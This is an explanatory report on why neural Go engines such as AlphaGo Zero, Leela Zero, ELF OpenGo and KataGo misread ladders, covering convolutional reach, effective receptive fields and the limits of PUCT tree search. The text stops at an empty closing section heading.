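# Ladders and long-range reading errors in neural Go engines

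## Ladders in Go and how neural engines choose a move

A ladder is a way of capturing stones in Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory. The attacker repeatedly threatens the same stones and the defender runs, so the chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge or meets a stone that lets the defender escape. Beginners learn ladders almost immediately. Way to Go's *45 Kyu Problems*, a lesson for new players, ends with the proverb that you shouldn't play Go if you don't know the ladder.

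Neural network programs have beaten the best human Go players since 2016, but some of them misread ladders. Facebook's engine ELF OpenGo won all twenty of its games against four leading professionals, yet Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that the model never fully mastered ladders. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites this as an example of the remaining imperfections in superhuman game programs. Ladders are difficult because a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the ladder captures anything.

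### Liberties, atari and capture

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections, or points. Black and White take turns placing one stone on any empty point, and stones don't move after that. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines (diagonals don't count) form a group. An empty point next to a group is a *liberty* of that group. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group *captures* the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. The player who occupies and surrounds more of the board at the end wins, after a small bonus to White for moving second.

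A player whose group is in atari can play on its last liberty to try to gain new ones, or capture a surrounding stone that is itself in atari. If extending brings the group to three liberties, the chase is normally over, because the attacker's next move still leaves two. If it brings the group to only two, as every extension in a ladder does, the attacker can put it straight back into atari.

### One ladder, played twice

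Points are given as (column, row), counting from the lower left corner. White, the defender, has a stone at (4,4). Black, the attacker, has stones at (3,4), (4,3) and (5,3). The rest of the board is empty and it is Black's turn. White's stone has two liberties, (5,4) and (4,5).

Black plays (4,5), which is atari. White runs to the last liberty, (5,4), and the two White stones now have liberties at (6,4) and (5,5). Black must play (6,4), in front of the stone White has just played, because an atari at (5,5) would let White extend to (6,4) and gain three liberties. Pandanet's *Day Eight*, a beginners' lesson from a Go server, describes the whole technique as chasing from the side toward which the stones are escaping. White's only move is then (5,5), which again gives the stones exactly two liberties. After these four moves, the position at the head of the chase is the same as at the start,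 shifted one column to the right and one row up.

After eight moves the lower left of the board looks like this, with X for Black and O for White:

```
7  . . . . . . . .
6  . . . . X O . .
5  . . . X O O X .
4  . . X O O X . .
3  . . . X X . . .
2  . . . . . . . .
1  . . . . . . . .
   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

From here the pattern just repeats.

| Moves | Black: atari | White runs | Black: atari | White runs |
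|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | (4,5) | (5,4) | (6,4) | (5,5) |
| 5–8 | (5,6) | (6,5) | (7,5) | (6,6) |
| 9–12 | (6,7) | (7,6) | (8,6) | (7,7) |
| 41–44 | (14,15) | (15,14) | (16,14) | (15,15) |
| 53–56 | (17,18) | (18,17) | (19,17) | (18,18) |

At move 57 Black plays (18,19), on the top edge. White runs to (19,18), but the board ends there, so this time the extension leaves only one liberty, in the corner. Black fills it on move 59 and captures 30 stones, which makes this a *working* ladder. A sensible White player foresees this and never runs, since each step of the chase adds two more stones to the loss.

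If the same position has one extra White stone at (16,16), twelve diagonal points from (4,4), the first 44 moves are the same. White's leading stone is then at (15,15), with liberties at (16,15) and (15,16), both adjacent to the extra stone. Black can occupy only one of them. White plays the other on move 46, connecting to the extra stone and gaining at least three liberties. The ladder is *broken*, and the stone at (16,16) is a *ladder breaker*.

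Black is also in serious trouble by then. The chase has left 23 unconnected Black stones along the path, each with just two liberties. A White stone at (14,16) would put two of them in atari at once, and there are similar points all along the path. So Black's first move, (4,5), is excellent on one board and disastrous on the other, although the two boards are identical at every point within eleven lines of White's original stone.

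A ladder takes about 4d moves to reach a breaker d diagonal points away, because two moves by each side advance the chase one point along the diagonal. If White's leading stone is at (k,k), for example, Black plays (k,k+1), White (k+1,k), Black (k+2,k) and White (k+1,k+1). For d = 12 this gives 48 moves, but contact came at move 46 because White could connect to the breaker without reaching its point.

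The path of this ladder is six diagonals wide, and a White stone anywhere on it ahead of the ladder lets White escape. White's running stones fill the middle two diagonals, and Black's stones fill the diagonal on either side. A White stone on any of these four connects with the running stones. A White stone on either of the outer two takes a liberty from a passing Black stone and leaves it in atari, so White escapes by capturing it. A lone stone outside the path has no effect. For example, a White stone at (12,14) breaks the ladder above, but if the stone is one line higher, at (12,15), Black captures everything.

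Black's own stones also affect the ladder. With a Black stone at (10,10), White runs into it on move 22 and dies on move 23, so the chase never reaches the White stone at (16,16). Pandanet's exercises for beginners shift a distant White stone by a line, or add a Black stone beside it and shift that, and these changes reverse the answer. Reading a ladder correctly requires finding which stones lie on its path and which of them the chase meets first.

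### Why ladders are easy to read, and when they aren't

Reading 46 moves ahead is easier in a ladder than in an ordinary Go position because nearly every move is forced. In an ordinary position, each player has up to 362 options per turn (every point, plus passing). In a ladder, White has one way to run. Black has two possible ataris, but in a plain ladder the wrong one fails immediately, so the tree of possibilities is close to a single line.

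People exploit this in different ways. In *Practicing reading ladders*, philosophyandgo asked other players how to avoid losing track of a ladder across an open board. One suggested drawing the diagonals that the capturing stones would follow and checking for stones on or next to them. Another objected that such shortcuts only confuse learners, who should read stone by stone. Several recommended an exercise from the professional Toshiro Kageyama, in which the player slides the distant stones down the diagonal until the ladder is only five or six steps long, reads it, then slides them back out a little at a time. The exercise works because a long ladder repeats the same step as a short one, so someone who understands the step can apply it at any length.

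A short program can read ladders just as well. David Wu, who wrote the engine KataGo and posts on Go forums as lightvector, described the method in *Combinatoric ladder* (2019). The attacker must always give atari, and the defender either runs or captures. The program tries every line of play within these limits and counts a line as a failure if the attacker runs out of ataris. Even a ladder that crosses the whole board usually takes only a few hundred to a few thousand positions, which a computer can search quickly.

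Ladders are hard for such a program because of the number of combinations it must read, rather than their length. Another player posted a composed problem in the same discussion that runs to 177 moves, but Wu judged it easier for a simple algorithm than Wu's own puzzle, which people find fairly simple. In Wu's puzzle, the defender reaches six nearly independent forks and can choose at each how far to run before going on to the next. With 10 to 20 choices per fork, a naive program has to refute roughly 10⁶ to 20⁶ combinations.

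Crâşmaru and Tromp (2001) proved in *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* that deciding whether a ladder works is, in general, among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory (formally, polynomial in the size of the board). Nobody knows a fast general method for any problem of that kind. Their proof adapts an earlier one by Lichtenstein and Sipser, who showed that Go as a whole is at least this hard by making the result of a game depend on whether one large group is captured. *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, by Wolfe, cites both the ladder result and a stronger one by Robson, which puts Go under Japanese rules in a class believed to be harder still.

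The errors of neural engines must have to do with how the engines work, not with this theorem. The theorem is about boards of unlimited size and positions built to contain many real choices. The ladders that engines have misread are mostly simple, with one running group, one path and perhaps one breaker, and Wu's short procedure solves those almost instantly.

### How an AlphaZero-style engine picks a move

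All the engines relevant to this report share a design that DeepMind developed for Go in 2017 and then generalised as AlphaZero. It combines a neural network, a search that uses the network, and a training loop in which the program plays against itself.

The network takes in the board as a stack of 19-by-19 grids, which mark features such as the current player's stones and the opponent's stones. It has two outputs. The *policy* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next move. The *value* is a single number, an estimate of who will win.

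The network has many convolutional layers between its input and output. A convolutional layer computes new numbers for every point from the numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, using the same formula everywhere on the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that this suits Go because the rules are the same at every point and liberties depend on adjacent points. They considered chess a less natural fit, partly because its rules include long-range interactions, such as a queen crossing the board in one move. Go has no such rule, but in a ladder, a long series of local captures and threats adds up to an interaction just as long as the queen's. Information about a distant breaker therefore has to travel through many layers before it can influence the output near the fight.

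The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass, called a *visit* here (also called a simulation, playout or rollout), starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At each step it favors moves with good values so far, a high probability from the policy, and few earlier visits. When the walk reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once, and the engine adds it to the tree and includes its value in the averages of all the moves that led there. After a set number of visits, the engine plays the most-visited move.

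Search makes the engine much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, the first engine of this type, with and without its search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program 5,185.

In the earlier ladder, with Black to play and a White stone at (16,16), an engine can avoid the blunder in two ways. The network may give the right answer directly, if information about the distant stone has reached the relevant part of its calculation and training has taught it what that stone implies. Otherwise the search has to follow the chase for about 46 moves, until the escape is visible on the board. No separate routine plays the sequence out. The first AlphaGo did supplement its value network with fast games played to the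 end from positions in the tree, but AlphaGo Zero dropped them and relied on the network's evaluation of the position where each visit stopped. If visits stop halfway along the diagonal, the network has to evaluate an unfinished ladder, and it may get that wrong too.

Training begins with a network whose numbers are random. The program plays games against itself and runs a search at every move. For each position it stores the board, the share of visits that each move received, and the eventual winner. Then it adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's distribution of visits and its value comes closer to the actual result. The improved network guides the search in the next games, and so on. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

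(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game, v the predicted value, π the search's distribution over moves, p the network's policy, and θ the network's adjustable numbers, which the last term keeps small. Nobody tells the network which ladders work. It gets better at them only as far as that helps it to predict visits and winners.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes training as a feedback loop in which the network learns from a stronger player that is itself the same network plus reading. Both usually improve as a result. But when the network misjudges a ladder and the search fails to correct it, the training data for that move contain the same mistake. The result of the game can still provide a correction, but a noisy one, because a single win or loss reflects every move of the game.

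### The engines

DeepMind's original AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. It had separate policy and value networks, and the policy network first learned from human experts' moves.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 with *zero training*, which means learning from self-play alone, given only the rules and the stones on the board. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days became the strongest version of AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues noted with some surprise that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than other basic ideas of the game. In December 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It also simplified training by continually updating one network, whereas AlphaGo Zero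 had let a new network take over self-play only after it beat the old one in 55% of test games.

DeepMind published its methods but not its programs, so others rebuilt them. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017. Volunteers ran its self-play on their own computers, donating time on their graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Facebook built its own reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, and an early version played the twenty games against professionals in 2018. The final model was trained on 2,000 GPUs, and Tian and colleagues published it in 2019 with the code and 20 million self-play games.

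KataGo appeared in 2019, and Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Like the others, it starts from random play, but it departs from the pure recipe in two ways that matter for ladders. Some of its layers pool information from the whole board at once, and ordinary code identifies which stones a ladder can capture and passes that information to the network. KataGo is still widely used, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* counts it among the best open-source Go programs at the end of 2025.

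## How far a convolutional network can see across the board

In the ladder that starts at (4,4), a single White stone at (16,16) determines whether Black's first move, (4,5), is good or terrible. For the network to judge the move correctly without search, information about that stone has to reach (4,5) before the network produces its output. In AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, nearly all the layers that could carry this information are convolutions, each of which links only nearby points.

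### One point per convolution

At each layer the network holds a list of numbers for every point on the board. Each place in the list is a *channel*, and these networks typically have 192 or 256 of them. A 3x3 convolution computes a new list for each point from the old lists at that point and its eight neighbours (diagonal neighbours count here, though they don't for liberties). For one output channel at the point (i,j), the calculation is

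y(i,j) = max(0, b + Σ w(c,p,q) · x(c, i+p, j+q))

where the sum runs over all input channels c, and p and q each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which are the same at every point of the board. Replacing negative results with zero is what allows a network to express conditions such as "this point is empty and that one has a White stone".

After one 3x3 convolution, a stone at (16,16) can affect the numbers computed at (15,15), and after two it can affect those at (14,14). After n such layers, the numbers at a point depend on a square that extends n points in every direction. This square is the point's *receptive field*, and n is the network's reach. A 5x5 convolution adds two points of reach, and a 1x1 convolution adds none because it only mixes the channels at a single point. A residual block adds two because it contains two 3x3 convolutions, and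 adding its input back point by point doesn't extend the reach.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, describes a policy network with one 5x5 layer, eleven 3x3 layers and a final 1x1 layer, so it reaches 2 + 11 = 13 points. Wu describes KataGo networks of four sizes, all of which begin with a 5x5 convolution. AlphaGo Zero's network begins with a 3x3 convolution. The "20-block" version has 19 residual blocks, because the block count includes that first layer.

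| Network | Reach from convolutions | Left over after crossing 18 points |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo policy network, 2016 | 2 + 11 = 13 | none |
| KataGo, 6 blocks | 2 + 12 = 14 | none |
| KataGo, 10 blocks | 2 + 20 = 22 | 4 |
| KataGo, 15 blocks | 2 + 30 = 32 | 14 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 1 + 38 = 39 | 21 |
| KataGo, 20 blocks | 2 + 40 = 42 | 24 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 1 + 78 = 79 | 61 |

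Opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. The two smallest networks can just about connect (16,16) to (4,5), which takes 12 steps. But suppose the ladder starts at (3,3) and the breaker is at (18,18), 15 points away. Then no amount of training would let their convolutions tell the working ladder from the broken one at the place where it starts. (AlphaGo had some protection, because ordinary code read ladders for it and passed in the results.)

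Small networks run into this limit in practice. Wu, writing as lightvector, described an example in notes on early experiments published in 2017 and 2018. A group needs two eyes (enclosed empty spaces) to be safe from capture, and a network had to save a group by making its second eye. The network found the move when the threatened eye was nearby, but stopped suggesting it when the two ends of the group were too far apart for its convolutions to span.

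In AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network, the first convolution and the first nine residual blocks together reach 19 points, enough to cross the board, and ten more blocks follow. Tian and colleagues found that ELF OpenGo, which also has 20 blocks, never fully mastered ladders, so limited reach alone can't explain the weakness.

### What a network needs besides reach

Information about a stone is useless if it reaches the right point with no layers left to combine it with the local position. The number of spare layers depends on how the network does the calculation. In one possible method, information about breakers spreads down the diagonals until it meets a ladder, which takes at most 18 convolutions. Another method would carry information about the ladder out to the breaker and bring the answer back. A full round trip takes 36 convolutions, so AlphaGo Zero's smaller network would have only three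 to spare. In an interview with Go Magic, Wu makes a similar point about AlphaZero, where information needed many layers to travel across the board and back.

The network also needs a rule for passing the signal along. Consider a ladder running up and to the right, and simplify its path to a single diagonal. The rule for each point would be roughly this:

- If the defender has a stone here, the result is "escape".
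- If the attacker has a stone here, or the board ends, the result is "capture".
- If the point is empty, copy the result from the next point up and to the right.

One convolution can perform one copying step. It adds the neighbour's signal to a number that marks the point as empty, subtracts one, and replaces a negative total with zero, so the signal is copied only if the point is empty. Each further step needs another layer. If training produces a less efficient version that uses a whole two-convolution residual block per step, the signal moves at half the speed and needs 18 of AlphaGo Zero's 19 residual blocks to cross the board.

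The real path is six diagonals wide, which makes the job harder. A 3x3 window covers points on only five diagonals, with a single point on each of the outermost two. So the network has to gather information from the sides of the path as well as pass it along, and it has to determine exactly where the path ends.

Finally, ladders run in four directions, and a rule for one direction doesn't work in the others. A convolution uses the same weights everywhere on the board, so a rule that works in one corner also works in the middle, but weights that copy a signal from the upper right don't copy one from the lower left. Silver, Huang and colleagues say that forcing the weights to be symmetrical may help small networks but harms larger ones, because it stops the middle layers from detecting specific asymmetric patterns. A signal that travels one way along a diagonal is such a pattern. They instead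 trained on all eight rotations and reflections of each position, and AlphaGo Zero's training did the same. This gives the network equal numbers of examples for every direction, but it still has to store the rule four times.

Convolutional networks can learn to read ladders. lightvector trained small networks to label every group that a ladder could capture, instead of predicting moves. Three or four residual blocks were enough to solve ladders up to about ten points long, close to the maximum that their convolutions could reach. The networks must therefore have learned to pass information across the board almost as far per layer as the convolutions allow. They gave working ladders near the limit a probability of about 70%, compared with more than 95% for shorter ones. They had particular trouble with stones near the edge of the ladder's six-diagonal path.

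### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The arithmetic above counts a distant stone as within reach if it can affect the output at all. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) call the region of all such inputs the *theoretical* receptive field, and contrast it with the *effective* receptive field, where inputs have more than a negligible influence. They measure influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to an input, which is how much the output changes per tiny change in that input.

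Influence falls off with distance because there are fewer routes. A number at the centre of the field can reach the output in a huge number of ways, wandering to neighbouring points and back as it passes through the layers. A number at the extreme corner has exactly one route, which takes a diagonal step at every layer. Luo and colleagues first work this out for a stack of n identical k-by-k convolutions with equal weights and no nonlinear step. The influence follows a bell curve with standard deviation

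√(n(k² − 1)/12)

In a network with n layers of 3x3 convolutions, the bell curve describing how strongly input points influence an output has a standard deviation of √(2n/3). Doubling the depth therefore doubles the theoretical reach but widens the bell curve by a factor of only about 1.4.

With AlphaGo Zero's 39 convolutions, the standard deviation is 5.1 points. A stone 12 diagonal points away has about 0.4% of the influence of a stone at the point itself, and one 18 diagonal points away has about three millionths. With 79 convolutions, the standard deviation is 7.3 points, and the stone 12 points away has about 7%. These figures describe an idealised network, but they show how a ladder breaker can be well inside the theoretical receptive field and still have little effect on the output. Training has the same problem, because the corrections that adjust the weights travel back along the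 same routes, so corrections related to a distant stone are very weak at first.

Real networks differ from this because the shortcuts in residual blocks make the effective field smaller, while training makes it larger. Luo and colleagues trained a network with 17 residual blocks to classify photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Its theoretical field was 74 by 74 pixels, but its effective field still didn't fill the image after growing considerably during training. The network is close in depth to AlphaGo Zero's smaller one, and the edge of the photograph is only 16 pixels from the centre.

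The comparison has limits, because the effective field is an average over many inputs. A stone at (16,16) has no bearing on (4,5) in most positions, so a network that read every ladder perfectly could still have a small average field. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) shows how much the field can vary within a single image-smoothing network. The effective field grew with stronger smoothing at points away from any edge, but stayed small at every setting for points on strong edges. A Go network could likewise have a long, narrow field when there is a ladder on the board and a compact one otherwise. The bell curve best describes an untrained network, and training has to build up the influence of distant stones from there.

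lightvector thought something of this kind might be slowing down AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, which took a long time to learn long-distance effects despite having more than enough layers. The notes cite research suggesting that a network's "effective depth" grows more slowly than its actual depth. A small forum test points the same way. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Leela Zero network with 20 blocks needed some search to judge a ladder, while one with 40 blocks seemed to judge it correctly at once. Both have enough reach to cross the board, so a difference between them would have to come from something else. But this was one position, and the poster wanted to test many more.

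### Why whole-board layers don't settle it

Some layers do connect the entire board in one step. KataGo's *global pooling* is the best documented, and it works like this in the 20-block network:

1. The network sets aside 64 of its 256 channels partway through a block.
2. For each of them it computes the average over the whole board, the same average scaled by the board's width, and the maximum. This gives 192 numbers. (The scaled average is there because KataGo plays on several board sizes. On a 19-by-19 board it is just half the ordinary average.)
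3. A further layer turns the 192 numbers into one adjustment for each of the other 192 channels.
4. The network adds each adjustment to its channel, by the same amount at every point.

Three of the 20 blocks use pooling, and so does the policy output. In Wu's tests, KataGo without pooling needed about 1.6 times as much training to reach the same strength.

But an average or a maximum doesn't record where on the board it came from. Moving a lone White stone from (12,14) to (12,15) turns a broken ladder into a working one without changing the number of White stones or the local pattern around the stone. Unless the convolutions have already combined information about the stone and the ladder, the pooled numbers are practically the same on both boards. A network could get around this by using a separate channel for each diagonal, but a Go board has 74 diagonals, 37 in each direction, and the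 20-block network pools only 64 channels. Even with enough channels, the maximum along a diagonal wouldn't show which stone the chase meets first.

Global pooling suits questions whose answer is the same everywhere on the board. In his interview with Go Magic, Wu gives the examples of who is ahead and whether there is a *ko*. A ko is a position in which the players could recapture single stones forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before retaking. When lightvector examined 16 pooled channels in an early network, one responded to ko fights, which led the network to suggest forcing moves all over the board. Others responded to the stage of the game, the latest moves, urgent areas and each side's territory, but none of the 16 was a ladder detector.

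AlphaGo Zero's output layers span the whole board, although the network has no global pooling. Its policy output reduces the 256 channels to two numbers per point, then scores each possible move with a fixed weighted sum of all 722 numbers. A number at (16,16) can therefore directly raise or lower the score of (4,5), but it does so by the same amount whether or not there is a ladder at (4,4). A weighted sum can't make a stone's effect depend on whether there is a ladder elsewhere, so the earlier layers have to combine that information.

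The value output can do slightly more, because it has a layer of 256 units with a nonlinear step before the final number. But it receives only one number per point, and its weights aren't shared between parts of the board. It would have to learn each combination of ladder and breaker locations separately.

### Are ladders unusually hard to learn?

When the AlphaGo Zero paper came out in 2017, Brian Sheppard wondered in a computer-go mailing list thread titled *AlphaGo Zero* whether the program learned ladders late in training as a side effect of how its network represents the board. Another participant replied with two arguments.

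The first explanation was that in self-play, understanding ladders isn't much help if neither player understands them, and the result of a game that depends on a ladder is close to random. A poster in *Leela Zero Stuck* similarly argued that small networks have no reason to avoid a dangerous ladder when the opponent can't read it either. This explains slow learning better than permanent failure, because game results still provide a noisy correction.

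The second argument was that ladders are hard to learn step by step. A network can learn which groups are safe from capture by starting with simple cases and moving on to harder ones. But according to this participant, a ladder isn't local, and its features have to build up through many layers before they are useful.

Short ladders are simple cases, because a ladder breaker three points away requires only three copying steps. Getting from three steps to twelve is harder. A convolutional network can't repeat one step, as a person does, because it has different weights in each layer. Learning to copy a signal in layer 3 doesn't help layer 4, which has to learn the same operation again from longer and rarer examples.

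Tian and colleagues similarly suspect that convolutional networks lack the right *inductive bias* for ladders and fall back on memorising specific situations. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. Convolution's bias is very useful for Go because a local pattern learned in one place applies everywhere, but it doesn't include a tendency to treat a long diagonal as one short step repeated many times. Tian and colleagues raise their suspicion in their discussion and don't test it.

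Another of lightvector's experiments came closest to a test by building the missing tendency into the network. An added block shifted the rows of the board so that diagonals became columns, then computed running averages along them in all four directions. The averages gave most weight to the first stone encountered and little to empty points. A network with this block, trained to label ladders, gave decent answers in test positions well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

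The same block failed when the network had to learn ladders from human games by predicting the next move. lightvector's explanation was that strong players rarely start a ladder that doesn't work, so the games contain few examples of what happens if someone does. In another test, networks of four or five blocks learned to predict moves and label ladders at the same time. They learned many kinds of local captures but did poorly on long ladders, unless the ladder task was given so much weight that their move predictions got worse.

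The network's architecture and its training task both matter. These were small networks trained on human games, and lightvector expected that the results might differ with self-play.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Expected pattern of errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reach | A sharp cutoff at a distance set by the number of layers, and no such cutoff within the board at 20 blocks | More blocks, until the reach is 18 points |
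| Weak influence of distant stones | Errors increase gradually with distance, in ladders and in other long-range situations | Many more blocks, or layers that take longer steps |
| Wrong inductive bias | Common ladders are fine, but rotating or slightly shifting the position can produce an error at the same distance | Layers that carry signals along diagonals or link distant points directly |
| Weak training signal | Errors persist wherever self-play rarely punishes them | Training on ladder labels or selected ladder positions, with the same architecture |

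Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some evidence fits more than one. If a 40-block network reads ladders better than a 20-block network, that counts against a lack of reach. It fits weak influence, and it could fit memorisation, since a larger network can memorise more. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues add attention, which links any two points in a single layer, to an AlphaZero-style network. If attention improved ladder reading, that would fit both weak influence and the wrong inductive bias.

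Examining a network's activations, as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* does with Leela Zero, can sometimes show why it misreads a ladder. If the activations near the start of the ladder contain no information about the breaker, that information did not reach them. If they do contain it and the policy still gets the move wrong, the later layers are using it incorrectly.

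## Why tree search struggles with long forced sequences

A search can correct the network's misreading of a ladder only if enough visits follow the ladder sequence. AlphaZero-style engines choose which moves to explore one visit at a time, and moves that look better at first can take visits away from the ladder.

### The selection rule

At each position on the way down the tree, the search picks the move a with the highest score:

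score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of all the positions that the search has evaluated through move a. It runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win).
- P(a) is the policy's probability for the move.
- N(a) is the number of visits the move has had, and Σ N(b) is the total for all moves in that position.
- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration.

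Silver and colleagues describe this rule as a variant of the PUCT algorithm but don't give a value for c. Tian and colleagues chose 1.5 for ELF OpenGo and warn that too high a value makes the search shallower. Wu set it to 1.1 in KataGo.

The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a move is visited and grows as the search visits other moves. An unvisited move has no average yet, so AlphaGo Zero gives it a value of 0. Leela Zero gives it the value of the position before the move, minus a penalty that grows with the total probability of the moves already tried, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide to Leela Zero's chess counterpart. Spight and xela traced Leela Zero's visits one by one in *Exploring LZ's search algorithm* and found that this penalty usually keeps the tree narrow and deep. The search widens only when the moves with the highest policy probabilities turn out worse than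 expected.

Take the ladder from (4,4) with the White breaker at (16,16). Black has just played (4,5), and White should run to (5,4). Suppose the network has missed the breaker. It gives running a probability of 20% and a move in an open corner 60%, with the rest spread thinly over the board. It values the position at −0.3 for White after running and at +0.1 after the corner move. If those values don't change, c is 1.5 and unvisited moves start at 0, the search goes like this:

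| Visit | Score of the corner move | Score of running | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | corner (tie, higher policy) |
| 2 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | corner |
| 3 | 0.1 + 0.42 = 0.52 | 0 + 0.42 = 0.42 | corner |
| 4 | 0.1 + 0.39 = 0.49 | 0 + 0.52 = 0.52 | running |
| 5 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 | −0.3 + 0.30 = 0.00 | corner |

The search visits the running move once, then doesn't return to it until visit 18 and next at visit 33. With the 1,600 visits per move that AlphaGo Zero used in self-play, the running move would get about 28. White connects to the breaker on move 46 of the ladder, so at least 45 visits have to go through the running move before the escape appears in the tree. In this example, that takes about 3,900 visits in total.

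In a search of n visits, a move that looks worse than the favourite by D gets roughly c · P · √n / D visits, where P is the probability the network assigns to the move and c is a constant. Doubling its visits therefore takes four times as much search. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that raising ELF OpenGo's search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits generally improved its ladder play but left some mistakes. When P is very low, even an enormous search may barely test the move. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a player gave Leela Zero 1.3 million visits, and in the line it preferred, only three of them tested the move that starts the escape. After the player put that move on the board, the attacker's estimated chances fell within 2,000 visits.

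### How many visits a ladder takes

Each visit adds one position to the tree, so even with a perfect policy, a search needs at least 48 visits, all down the same line, to read a 48-move ladder. That is only 3% of AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 visits per move, so the minimum is manageable. The search usually needs more than the minimum because of the value estimates for positions along the way.

A wrong value halfway through a ladder can turn the search away from it. After 24 moves of the broken ladder, White is running with 13 stones. A network that misses the breaker evaluates this large group as about to die and gives White a very low value. That value lowers the average of every running move that led there, so the search tries other moves for White. The error can grow with each step because White has more stones to lose. A 10-block Leela Zero network tested in *How LZ reads out ladders* stopped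 reading a broken ladder halfway in this way, with the attacker's chances at 79%.

Reaching the end of the sequence isn't enough either, because Q is an average. Suppose the first 47 positions each get a value of +0.3 for Black, and the 48th, where White has escaped, gets −0.9. The average for Black's first move drops only from 0.30 to 0.275. Pushing it below zero takes another 15 visits with the same result. In the meantime, the search also has to check whether Black could have played differently earlier in the sequence.

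Spight and xela recorded this kind of delay in a capturing problem without a ladder. On visit 52, Leela Zero reached a position where it gave White a 5.6% chance of winning. Because two of Black's moves leading there had a low policy probability, the search had to return to the position repeatedly before that evaluation affected its choice of move at the root.

### Are long sequences too improbable?

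Facebook AI (2019) offered another explanation when it announced a retrained version of ELF OpenGo. It said that tree search is probabilistic, so a long run of correct moves is unlikely even if each move is likely on its own. If the search picks the right move 90% of the time, the chance of getting 48 in a row is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.006. At 99% per move, the chance is about 0.62.

This doesn't hold for PUCT, which always takes the move with the highest score. Each visit follows the tree that earlier visits built, so it only has to get one move further than the last one did. The claim would be correct if every visit started afresh and drew its moves at random from the policy.

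The number of visits needed to read a ladder can depend heavily on how the network divides probability among the wrong moves. Suppose the right move has a probability of 90% at every step, and the network gives every position the same value, so the values offer no guidance. If ten other moves share the remaining 10% equally, none of them gets a visit until the right move has had 90. The first 48 visits therefore all follow the ladder, and the search reaches its end at move 48. If one other move has the whole 10%, it gets every tenth visit at each position, and the search needs about 880 visits to reach move 48. In both cases, drawing moves at random according to their probabilities would give each attempt a 0.6% chance of following all 48 right moves.

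Wu notes that when all values are equal, PUCT divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy. With one rival move at every step, Facebook's figure still describes the share of visits that reach move 48 in a very long search, which is close to 0.6%. The ladder's outcome therefore has little weight in the averages near the top of the tree. But values are rarely equal, and the search concentrates visits on lines that keep looking good, while giving lines that look bad far fewer than the policy alone would. A ladder's length does the most harm when the network also misjudges the positions along it.

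### Solving the same ladder again and again

Wu has pointed out on a Go forum that even if the search follows a ladder to the end and reads it correctly, this settles the ladder in only one variation. When the same ladder comes up in another variation, the search has to solve it from scratch and may fail.

The tree stores visit counts and averages for whole-board positions, so it has nowhere to record a fact such as "the ladder from (4,4) is broken". If the players exchange a pair of moves in a far corner, they create a new position with its own branch, even though the ladder hasn't changed. Five such exchanges, each of which may or may not have been played, give 2⁵ = 32 positions containing the same ladder. Reading the ladder once in each position, at 46 visits per reading, would take 1,472 visits.

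Some engines can share work between branches, but only when the branches reach the same position. *Montecarlo Graph search* explains that ordinary tree search repeats its work when different orders of play lead to such a position, and that a search built as a graph can merge the duplicates. AlphaGo Zero's 40-block version used a table for these repeated positions. Neither method would merge the 32 positions above, because each has different stones on the board.

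A person reads a ladder once and rereads it only when a new stone could affect it. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a discussion with Tryss, ez4u and others, one participant said that people can combine the results of local searches, whereas Monte Carlo tree search (the family that includes PUCT) always searches the whole board. To copy the human method, an engine would have to know which stones the result depends on. Wu knew of no good way to build this into a search guided by a neural network.

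### A ladder ten moves deep

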